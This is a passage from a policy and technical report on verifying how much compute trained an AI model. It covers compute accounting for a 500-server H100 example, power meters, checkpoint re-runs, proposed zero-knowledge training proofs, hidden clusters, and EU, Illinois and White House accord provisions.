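| Current probe on each accelerator | Only if that accelerator has a probe | The probe covers every route by which the chip gets power. |
| Power meter for a server, rack or site | It includes the accelerator's power but cannot identify it | The meters cover every supply, including generators, and no battery sits between a meter and the accelerators. |
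| Network taps | Yes, if the accelerator exchanges data with other servers | The taps cover every link between servers and every link out of the cluster. |

Current probes may be difficult to fit in a training cluster. The H200 in both experiments was a plug-in card with its own power cable, and even then Kimpson's probe missed the current supplied through the card's slot. The accelerators in large training servers are usually modules that draw all their power from the board beneath them, so there may be no separate cable to clamp. A meter on the whole server's supply would be easier to install, but it would combine the signals of eight accelerators, the processors and the fans.

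The operator must also be unable to move, bypass or disconnect the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an external probe to need protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors who open the 500 servers to install the sensors can also count the eight accelerators in each, regardless of how many the hypervisor shows to a guest.

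## Reconciling declared work with the capacity of the whole cluster

Once inspectors have counted the accelerators in the racks, a verifier can calculate the most computation the cluster could have done and subtract the work its operator declared. Researchers call this compute accounting. Because it starts from a physical count, a hypervisor cannot hide accelerators from it. The verifier then has to judge whether the unexplained accelerator-hours that remain would be enough for a reportable training run.

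### The procedure

1. Inspectors count the accelerators in every server and record their serial numbers.
2. The verifier multiplies the count by the length of the period to get the available accelerator-hours, and by the peak rate to get a ceiling in FLOP.
3. The operator lists everything the cluster did in that period, including failed runs, tests, other customers' jobs and time switched off.
4. The verifier checks a sample of the listed work.
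5. The verifier subtracts the hours that this work accounts for.
6. The verifier asks whether the remaining hours could hold a reportable run, either alone or as part of a declared one.

Scher and Thiergart leave the last step to the operator, who has to show that the remaining unverified hours are too few for a violation.

In the 500-server example, the guest reports cover 3,000 accelerators and the inspectors find 4,000. Over 90 days, the account looks like this:

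| | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours | Ceiling at the 16-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical count | 4,000 | 8.64 million | 3.08 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Guest reports | 3,000 | 6.48 million | 2.31 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Unexplained | 1,000 | 2.16 million | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The unexplained hours are too few for a separate 16-bit training run above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even at 100% utilisation. An 8-bit run could exceed the threshold, but it would need 65% utilisation, slightly above the usual range.

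However, the run's declared compute is 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, only 7.7 × 10^23 below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the 1,000 missing accelerators could make up that difference in about 23 days. A second reportable run is therefore unlikely, but the remainder is far too large to rule out that the declared run reached the threshold.

Unexplained hours should carry over from one accounting period to the next, because a training run can last longer than one period. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s need 293 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A verifier who reconciled the account every 90 days and discarded the unexplained hours each time would miss such a run.

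### Idle time, waste and recomputation

To subtract a declared job, the verifier has to know how many accelerator-hours it should have taken, which depends on how efficiently the chips ran it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to work this out.

One is to assume that the operator ran the job efficiently:

hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

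Suppose an honest developer trains on all 4,000 accelerators at 40% utilisation and declares the full 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50%, the job accounts for only 6.91 million accelerator-hours, and the developer appears to be hiding the other 1.73 million. If the verifier assumes 40% but the developer can reach 50%, the developer can finish the declared work early and use the same 1.73 million hours for something else. By assuming a higher utilisation, the verifier catches more cheating but also wrongly suspects more honest developers. The paper suggests using the best utilisation achievable in practice, and helping developers who fall short of it to improve their programs.

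Another way to check declared work is to estimate from power and other measurements how many operations the chips executed, and to allow a fixed number of executed operations for each declared one. This allowance has to cover the recomputation an honest developer does, or some of its operations will go unexplained, but an allowance larger than that would let a developer hide undeclared work. The two sides could agree in advance on a limit to recomputation, but banning it altogether would make training considerably less efficient.

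A verifier cannot combine the strictest assumptions of these two approaches, the highest efficiency and no recomputation, for the same training run. The fastest training programs often recompute some results because fetching them from memory would take longer.

The last option is to accept only hours when the accelerators' power use or data traffic matched the pattern expected from the declared job. The verifier could learn the pattern by running the job on similar hardware. An operator might find a way to produce the same pattern in fewer hours, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

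The verifier can exclude idle accelerators from the account if a meter shows that they were idle. Short waits within a job are not excluded, because the job's utilisation already includes them. Failed runs and abandoned experiments need their own entries, with enough saved data for the verifier to check them, because an operator could otherwise explain any gap between declared work and capacity as waste.

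An operator can also exaggerate its permitted work so that it appears to account for more hours than it took. It might list the same job twice, or submit a program with useless calculations that the chips never performed. The verifier can search for duplicates and inspect the code for calculations that don't affect the result, although the code check is harder, according to the paper.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to rule out some chip-hours as part of a large training run without knowing what the chips computed. Inspectors could restrict the network links around a group of, for example, 128 accelerators. The group could still answer users' requests, but could not exchange gradients with other groups fast enough to join a large training run. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s can perform about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, or 4% of the EU threshold. Recomputation does not weaken this argument,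 which depends on the links rather than on a count of operations. But the group could still generate private training data, which counts towards the EU total. Better methods of training over slow links would also make the restriction less effective.

### The energy balance

Electricity use offers a separate check on the 1,000 undeclared accelerators. Nvidia rates the H100 module found in eight-accelerator servers at up to 700 watts. At that rating, the 3,000 declared accelerators draw at most 2.1 megawatts, and all 4,000 draw at most 2.8 megawatts. Over 90 days, the declared accelerators could use about 4,500 megawatt-hours, and running the other 1,000 at full power would add about 1,500.

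A gap of that size can be hard to find from power readings because accelerators often run below their rated power. A reading of 2.1 megawatts could come from 3,000 accelerators running at 700 watts or 4,000 averaging 525 watts.

A meter on the whole site also records the servers' other components and the cooling. Suppose the verifier knows only the following:

- A working accelerator averages 70% to 100% of its rating, and an idle one draws 100 watts.
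- The other components in each server draw 1.5 to 3.5 kilowatts.
- Cooling and power losses add 10% to 40%.

These figures are assumptions for the example. They give the following ranges for the site:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 accelerators working, 1,000 idle | 2.6 MW | 5.5 MW |
| All 4,000 working | 3.0 MW | 6.4 MW |

Any reading between 3.0 and 5.5 megawatts is consistent with both, so the site meter would probably not settle the question.

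A meter on each server does better, especially if inspectors first run a known job on six accelerators and then on all eight. If working accelerators average 600 watts, idle ones draw 100 watts, and the other components draw 2.5 kilowatts, the server draws 6.3 kilowatts with six working and 7.3 with eight. The verifier could detect this 1-kilowatt difference if the test had established all other power use to within a few hundred watts. The operator could reduce the difference by running the accelerators more slowly, but they would then do less work.

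*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling and electrical equipment to check that no power supply bypasses the meters. Conditions also change during a run. Meta found that the speed of Llama 3's training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

### When the records disagree

Most discrepancies have innocent explanations, and the next check should be one that can tell these apart from hidden work.

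| Discrepancy | Innocent explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count more accelerators than the guests list. | Another customer has them, or they are spare or faulty. | Ask for the host's assignment log for every guest on the server. |
| The host's log has more accelerator-hours than the guest reports. | The developer ran safety tests, or another customer ran a job. | Find the extra hours in the job scheduler and billing records. |
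| The host's log has a gap of several days. | A disk failed or the logging software crashed. | Read the power and management-controller records for those days. |
| The chips executed more FLOP than the developer declared. | The program recomputed results, or some runs failed. | Re-run a segment of the job and measure both totals. |
| The chips report idle time while the server draws heavy power. | The fans were running hard, or nobody corrected the chip readings for clock speed. | Run a known job on that server and compare the two readings. |
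| The servers used less energy than the declared work needs. | The operator capped the chips' power or used a more efficient number format. | Look for an unmetered supply, then check whether the operator exaggerated the work. |
| Servers exchanged data when no job was on the list. | Staff were copying data or making backups. | Compare the times with the scheduler log and look for the regular bursts of training. |
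| The guest's clock shows a shorter run than the host's log. | The provider suspended the guest or moved it to another server. | Compare both with dated records from outside the server. |

Agreement between two records means little if the developer controls both.

Suppose the developer explains the 2.16 million missing hours like this:

| Explanation | Accelerator-hours | Counts towards the EU total? |
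|---|---|---|
| Switched off or awaiting repair | 0.26 million | No |
| Safety tests | 0.40 million | No |
| Generating private training data | 1.30 million | Yes |
| No explanation | 0.20 million | Unknown |

Generating data is inference, for which Scher and Thiergart use an illustrative utilisation of 20%. At that utilisation, the 1.30 million hours come to about 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP and raise the developer's total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the developer's explanation is honest, this total puts the model above the threshold. The verifier should also check the hours listed as safety tests, since the developer benefits from listing work there.

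If a discrepancy remains, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding in stages. The verifier would ask for clarification, then repeat the checks on the suspicious servers with larger samples. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount a facility's entire stock of material. Further steps would give the verifier more access to code and data, or stop the cluster while the investigation continues. A pause would prevent any further violation on those machines but could be very expensive for an innocent operator.

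### Re-running part of a declared job

In step 4 of the procedure, the verifier must check that the declared work took place. It can check a training run by repeating a small part of it. Training programs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. The operator keeps these together with the data, settings and random numbers the program used. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains the earlier one on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one.

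If the 500 servers saved a checkpoint every 2.4 hours, the 90-day run would have 900 segments of 9,600 accelerator-hours each. A separate cluster of 400 accelerators could repeat one segment in a day. Repeating ten segments would take ten days and about 1% of the original computation.

The chance of catching at least one false segment depends on how many there are:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of segments that are false and n is the number of segments the verifier repeats. If a quarter of the segments are false, repeating ten gives a 94% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one in 900 is false, the chance is about 1%.

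An operator could exploit this by joining the records of several small runs so that they look like one long run, with false segments only at the joins. To catch this, the verifier can run a test that takes little compute on every segment. For example, a model usually performs especially well on the data it has just trained on, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint does. It can also look for sudden jumps in the parameters.

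A segment that reproduces correctly could still be fake, because the "training" program might copy finished parameters out of a file disguised as data. The verifier can make this harder by requiring random starting parameters and a random data order, and by checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences. A fixed random order is also impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data during training.

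Re-running honestly reported work doesn't always give identical results, because accelerators can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The verifier has to allow for small differences without allowing enough to hide a false result. It also needs a cluster that both sides trust, since the re-run exposes the developer's code and model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method needs one to five years of development.

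A re-run also shows how many accelerator-hours the work requires. Suppose the verifier confirms that the declared run took 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP and finds that each segment needs 9,600 accelerator-hours. The run then needed all 8.64 million accelerator-hours the cluster had. The guest's device list was wrong and the reported 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP was too low, but the cluster had no hours left for a second run. If the verified work is only 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, it needed 6.48 million accelerator-hours, and the other 2.16 million remain unexplained.

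This works only if the second cluster resembles the first. A smaller cluster usually loses less time to communication, so it could make the original run look slower than it should have been.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to keep its model and data secret while proving that it followed a declared training procedure.

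Earlier proof systems are far too slow to verify a frontier training run. The fastest takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one input correctly, and a frontier run involves millions of training steps on a much larger model. These systems also convert the model's numbers into a form that suits the proof, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one the accelerators performed.

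In June 2026, Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that they expect to be much cheaper. It combines proofs with random checks and an outside record of network traffic:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to a particular model design, data set and set of starting parameters.
2. During training, the accelerators calculate hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes them.
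3. Taps owned by the auditor record hashes of the data that servers send one another. The developer cannot invent these to fit a false account.
4. The auditor chooses a step to check. The developer loads the saved parameters, repeats the step on its own accelerators and feeds the results into a proving program.
5. The program confirms that the results match the published hashes, checks a random sample of the calculations and produces a proof for the auditor.

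The developer could also prove during the run that its total compute was still below a legal threshold.

Peigné - Lefebvre and his co-authors estimate that training would cost 2% to 10% more, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run:

| Source of the extra cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Making the accelerators produce identical results every time | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Calculating the hashes | 0.5% to 1.5% |
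| Storing recent copies of the parameters | Below 0.1% |

The largest item comes from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, and a frontier run could behave differently. The figure for hashing assumes better software than exists now. The current software adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the total to about 3% to 12%. The total excludes the overhead of producing the proofs.

They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The central one is matching the results inside the accelerators with the data that crosses the network. Another involves a common technique that splits single layers of a model between accelerators. Making it produce identical results with current software reduces communication speed by 64% to 89%, so the design needs new code for it.

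The design covers only the pre-training of dense models in one data centre. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both of which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe as increasingly important at the frontier. The taps also cannot capture traffic between accelerators in the same server. The proposal is therefore a research plan, and a verifier cannot yet ask a developer for such a proof.

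### What a proof of declared work leaves out

Even a perfect proof would cover only the declared job, as would the signed receipts that chips could attach to their results. If the 1,000 hidden accelerators trained a different model, the proof would be the same as if they had been switched off.

The verifier can find the second model only by accounting for the remaining hours, or through evidence such as power use, network traffic or an employee's report. More proofs of the same kind would not help, because the developer would never request one for that model.

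*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates three tasks: checking declared work, finding undeclared work on known clusters, and finding unknown clusters. An operator who wants to hide a training run will choose the method the verifier is least likely to detect, so a verifier gains little by perfecting one task and neglecting the others.

### Runs split between providers

A developer could also divide a run between several cloud providers so that the account for each one balances. Erben and colleagues warn that this could defeat checks based on providers' records.

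Suppose the developer rents 1,000 H100s from each of four providers for 90 days. Each bill implies a ceiling of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit rate, so every provider can correctly report that its hardware could not have reached the EU threshold. Together, the four have a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so at 40% utilisation they can complete the whole run of 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP if they work as efficiently as a single cluster.

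They probably would not if they trained at the same time. Sending the 400 GB of gradients for a 200-billion-parameter model over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 32 seconds, while a training step takes about one second. The developer would have to compress the gradients or exchange them much less often, and the providers might still notice large, regular transfers between the sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in this kind of training to make small clusters increasingly useful for large runs.

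The developer could avoid most of that traffic by training at the first provider for a while, saving a checkpoint and continuing at the second. Only the checkpoint and the training data would have to move, and a single large transfer is not unusual for a cloud customer.

To detect either arrangement, someone has to add up each customer's use across all providers. Providers would therefore have to report customers who use far less compute than a complete run needs, and find out who owns them. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would need help from other governments to collect these records. They also suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for records as proof of compliance, but a dishonest developer could leave out a provider.

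### Clusters that nobody declared

An inspector can count only the accelerators in buildings that the verifier knows about. To account for the rest, the verifier can apply the same subtraction to chip deliveries. If the manufacturer delivered 5,000 H100s to a developer and inspectors find 4,000, the developer has to show what happened to the other 1,000. It may have sold them, returned them for repair or put them in storage, and each of these should leave a record that someone else also holds.

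Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find, and a developer could spread a training run across several small ones. Inspectors would record where the chips are, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that they stay there.

The records would have to be very accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 1% of 2 million went missing, that would be 20,000 accelerators, five times as many as in the example. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Chips sold before tracking began are even harder to account for, because the verifier has to reconstruct where they went.

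Satellite images, heat and purchases of specialised electrical equipment can point inspectors to a hidden site, although a cluster underground or inside an ordinary industrial building might escape notice. Building and running a hidden cluster also takes many people who could reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254, and neither count includes the construction and maintenance staff who would know about an undeclared building. Fewer people may need to be involved as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

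A model's abilities can also be evidence that its developer used more compute than it declared. Erben and colleagues point out that performance tends to improve predictably with training compute, so a regulator could estimate the compute from test results. But better training methods would also improve performance, so an unexpectedly good result is a reason to ask for the records, not proof of a hidden run.

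Finally, a developer could combine unexplained hours on a known cluster with a small undeclared cluster, keeping each below the level that would attract attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting each to half the overall threshold, which would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the EU threshold. The 2.16 million unexplained hours in the example could provide up to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit rate, so they would exceed the limit even if the developer had no other cluster.

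## Which layer to require under domestic rules and international agreements

A verifier who wants to check a cluster's declared work against its capacity needs access to buildings, servers and records that operators normally keep private. Either a law must grant that access or the operator must agree to it. The European Union, Illinois and a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies all provide for outside scrutiny of developers. Their provisions on access and audits do not specify which layer a compute figure should come from or expressly require records from the host or the hardware.

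### What the European Commission can demand

According to *Article 92*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that the developer is complying with the Act if the information it supplied on request was insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request technical access to the model, including its source code.

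*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for model evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights (its trained parameters), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the same access the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

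These powers are broad, but they concern access to the model, and a finished model may be hosted on a different cluster from the one that trained it. Employee-level access looks more useful for checking compute, because engineers can often read the job scheduler's log and, on a cluster the developer owns, the host's logs. The Commission would have to show that such access was appropriate to the evaluation, which seems reasonable to argue if the question is whether the developer should have notified it of a model. But these logs still come from systems the developer controls.

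Article 92 places the duty to give access on the company responsible for the model. An independent cloud company may have better records of the hardware, but the article does not require it to hand them over.

Fines can reach 3% of a developer's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market in the meantime. Until it uses these powers, the Commission relies on the developer's own compute estimate, for which its guidelines allow a 30% margin.

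### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they have substantially complied with the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but gives no method for counting those operations. Developers do not have to include training compute in the report they publish with each new model. The auditor examines the developer's safety framework, reports and internal controls, and can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for that purpose. Those materials might include hardware records, but the bill does not mention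 them.

The audit has a more basic weakness as a check on compute. A developer needs an auditor only if it has started training a model that will exceed the threshold, and the developer itself works out whether it has. Suppose its only large run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but a meter misses a quarter of the accelerators and reports 9 × 10^25. The developer would conclude that the law did not apply, so it would not hire the auditor who might have found the error.

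Federal legislators have circulated a draft of the "Great American AI Act", which would control auditors more strictly. DLA Piper reports that the federal government would license and oversee the auditors, although developers would still hire them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that it is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

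The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main commitments. Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls cover a model's behaviour and risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. None of the quoted commitments mentions training compute, so the accord does not require even a developer's estimate of it.

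Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also specifies no single way for the auditor to test, although the companies have agreed to meet and develop standards. They could add a compute check to those standards, or a new federal task force could recommend one. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, which would be early February 2027.

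### Cloud providers as domestic verifiers

Heim and colleagues argue in detail for relying on cloud providers, because these companies already hold the hardware records and a government can regulate them directly. Petrie and Aarne, who designed the tamper-resistant meter flexHEG, agree that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify compute use under domestic rules.

Requiring hypervisor logs works well when a developer rents virtual machines from an independent provider, because the provider's log covers every guest. If the developer rents whole servers instead, the provider can confirm only the hardware and the hours. To check how the developer used the servers, the regulator could require the developer either to run an approved hypervisor and attest it on every server, or to let the provider meter each server's power.

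If the developer owns the cluster, there is no separate provider to rely on. A domestic regulator therefore needs the power to enter the buildings that house the cluster, count the accelerators, and obtain the chipmaker's delivery records. These are ordinary regulatory powers and require no new technology.

### Why states would want hardware they can both inspect

Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no intermediary they all trust with such detailed knowledge of their AI programmes. A government has little reason to accept a cloud company's bill if the other government could order the company to falsify it. For a foreign verifier, the whole state is in effect the operator, so all three arrangements are equivalent to an owned cluster, even if the provider and the developer are separate companies. An exception would be a developer that rents servers from a provider in the verifier's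 own country.

If both sides had inspected the hardware, they would not need an intermediary. Petrie and Aarne add that a device used only for verification does not have to disable the accelerator when someone opens it. Tampering only has to leave visible evidence, because an operator could not tamper with many devices unnoticed. The ability to shut down a chip matters only if the agreement also has to prevent future violations. Petrie and Aarne would also require several named parties to approve any change to the device's rules, so that one government could not rewrite the rules alone.

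Such hardware would work in all three arrangements, because the hypervisor could not influence it. But it would cover only the chips that have it. Petrie and Aarne note that some countries are not allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips, so an agreement with those countries might depend on devices that inspectors can add to older chips.

### Using several layers

Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that together the layers would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

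The benefit of requiring several layers depends on the layers failing independently. If three checks each catch 60% of violations and their failures are unrelated, 6.4% of violations (0.4³) escape all three. But if the verifier uses a list that omits some of the operator's servers to decide where to install attested host logs, server power meters and network taps, all three will miss those servers.

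Information from staff fails for different reasons, which makes it especially valuable when the developer owns the cluster. A technician who installed the missing servers knows they exist, even if the logs omit them. In a rented cluster, employees of both the developer and the cluster's owner might notice the discrepancy. Baker and his co-authors consider these layers the most readily available but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

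The whistleblower protections in the Senate's version of the Illinois bill cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they might not cover a data-centre technician or billing clerk. The state's general whistleblower law would still apply to those workers.

### What is verifiable now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report led from the University of Oxford, seems more optimistic. It finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. A compute limit requires regulating computations in data centres, and the report's answer on whether states could verify this is "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. Its examples of what is possible today include pooling resources for a shared goal and, with political limitations, sharing knowledge of AI risks.

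That is close to the other positions. Baker and his co-authors expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Five years also falls within Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long it would take to replace frontier chips with ones that have a built-in meter. The sources largely agree that an international compute limit could not yet rely on technical measures alone.

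Harack and colleagues propose installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres. A separate data centre, which both sides had inspected, would analyse the sensitive information without revealing it to either. Because this hardware would not depend on the operator's software, it would suit all three arrangements. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres would need the hardware too.

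### The layers compared

| Layer | What it would catch | What it needs | What it reveals | When a verifier could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent provider's host and billing records | Accelerators and hours missing from a guest's report | Rules on keeping and sharing records | The customer's hardware and hours of use | Now |
| Attested host software | Altered logs or an unapproved hypervisor, on servers that report | Security chips and examined software | Software versions and device assignments | Partly now, depending on the cloud service |
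| Meter in or beside the accelerator | Work by every chip that has one, whichever guest used it | New chips, or devices added to old ones | Possibly only a FLOP total | After several years of development |
| Network taps | Undeclared jobs that use several servers | Taps on every link, and a trusted cluster for analysis | Traffic volumes, or data from sampled moments | After further research |
| Power and current sensors | Activity that does not match the declared work | Sensors on every power supply | When and how hard the chips worked | Simple power meters now, training detectors after field tests |
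| Inspections and delivery records | Accelerators missing from the inventory | A right of entry and the chipmaker's cooperation | The number and location of chips | Now, where the law allows |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any deception that staff know about | Legal protection and a secure channel | Whatever staff disclose | Now |

Current measures are good at finding missing accelerators but poor at gauging utilisation, so they are better suited to detecting a large undeclared run than to determining whether a declared run slightly exceeded a threshold.

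### Trade and state secrets

Developers object that compute records are valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as commercially sensitive. Anthropic has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead of publishing the information.

This suggests that secrecy is a reason to limit who sees the records, not to skip the check. The EU regulation requires the Commission's outside experts to keep business secrets confidential. The Illinois bill lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read documents on site. Such restrictions could make a compute audit impractical, because an auditor who cannot copy anything would struggle to compare 4,000 serial numbers with three months of device assignments. The developer could instead provide an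 isolated computer on its premises, where the auditor runs the comparison and takes away only the result.

States have a harder problem, because the same chips may do military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the openness needed to prove compliance is believed to make a state less secure. Two answers are their jointly inspected data centre and a meter that reveals only a total. With either, each side must be sure that the equipment contains no hidden way to extract more information. They also recommend keeping AI clusters away from sensitive military sites, which would at least make inspections easier to accept.

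### Surveillance and control

Baker and his co-authors acknowledge that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. A government able to see what every chip is doing could monitor ordinary users and businesses. If it could also switch chips off, it could punish a company for reasons unrelated to the rules.

The proposal's main safeguard is to check only operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. This would cover the 4,000-accelerator cluster but not a university with a few servers. The proposal would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action that works through the chips. A meter that cannot stop a chip avoids part of the danger and is enough to check a compute report.

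Harack and colleagues assume that large models could be trained across small sites. If they are right, a size limit that exempts small clusters would leave a way to train large models unseen, but including those clusters would extend monitoring to many more organisations. Chip registries could reduce this problem by letting a regulator track who owns large numbers of chips in total, wherever they are, and inspect only those owners.

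### Cost and penalties

Asking an independent provider to keep its billing records costs little, while new hardware would be expensive for developers and governments. Penalties affect how willing developers would be to bear such costs. The Illinois bill sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that considered only the money might pay the first fine rather than spend $2 million or more on cryptographic proofs of training for a $100 million run. The EU's fines are a stronger incentive, since 3% of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. But a large fine deters only if the regulator is likely to discover the violation, which depends on the quality of the evidence.

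### Mistaking a voluntary check for verification

Outside evaluators currently work without uniform rules, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them and the companies, with possible conflicts of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, the public or a legislator may hear that an auditor has examined a developer and wrongly assume that the auditor checked the total compute used in training.

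Voluntary access is available immediately and may go deeper than the law requires. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its commitments into law. However, assessing a model's risks is a different task from checking how much computation trained it. Employee-like access also has the same limitation for METR as for the Commission, because the records still come from the developer.

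An audit report could prevent the confusion by stating whether the auditor checked the compute figure, which records the auditor used and who controlled the hypervisor. The Illinois bill already requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to assess the expert's independence by considering any contract with the developer from at least the previous 12 months. It might not consider an evaluator independent enough if the developer had recently hired that evaluator under the accord.

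### When verification is worth the cost

A precise compute total is only as useful as the threshold it is compared with. Baker and his co-authors point out that confirming that a model's training stayed under a compute limit does not show that the limit addresses the underlying risk. Harack and colleagues assume that better algorithms may rapidly increase what developers can achieve with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of capability halved, a model as capable as the one in the 500-server example would need about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.23 × 10^25. It would then fall below the EU threshold, however accurately the compute was measured.

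Regulators could test models directly and pay less attention to compute, but researchers told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a system will behave in real use. Developers can also estimate compute before a model exists. Compute remains useful for deciding which models to examine first, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger.

A regulator does not need the same accuracy for every run. An independent provider's bill or a physical count is enough to show that the 500 servers could not have reached 10^26 FLOP, so Illinois could require nothing more. To check the EU threshold, the Commission would need utilisation records and perhaps a re-run of part of the job. If the developer accepts that its model is above the threshold, the exact total matters much less, and the regulator would do better to look for undeclared runs.

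Under an agreement between states that limits compute, by contrast, a run above the limit is a violation in itself, and the state responsible might gain a lasting advantage over those that complied. That could justify spending heavily on tamper-resistant hardware and overlapping checks. Because the hardware takes years to develop and install, governments that might want such an agreement have a reason to fund its development before negotiations start. Otherwise they would have to rely at first on inspections, delivery records, simple power meters and reports from staff.
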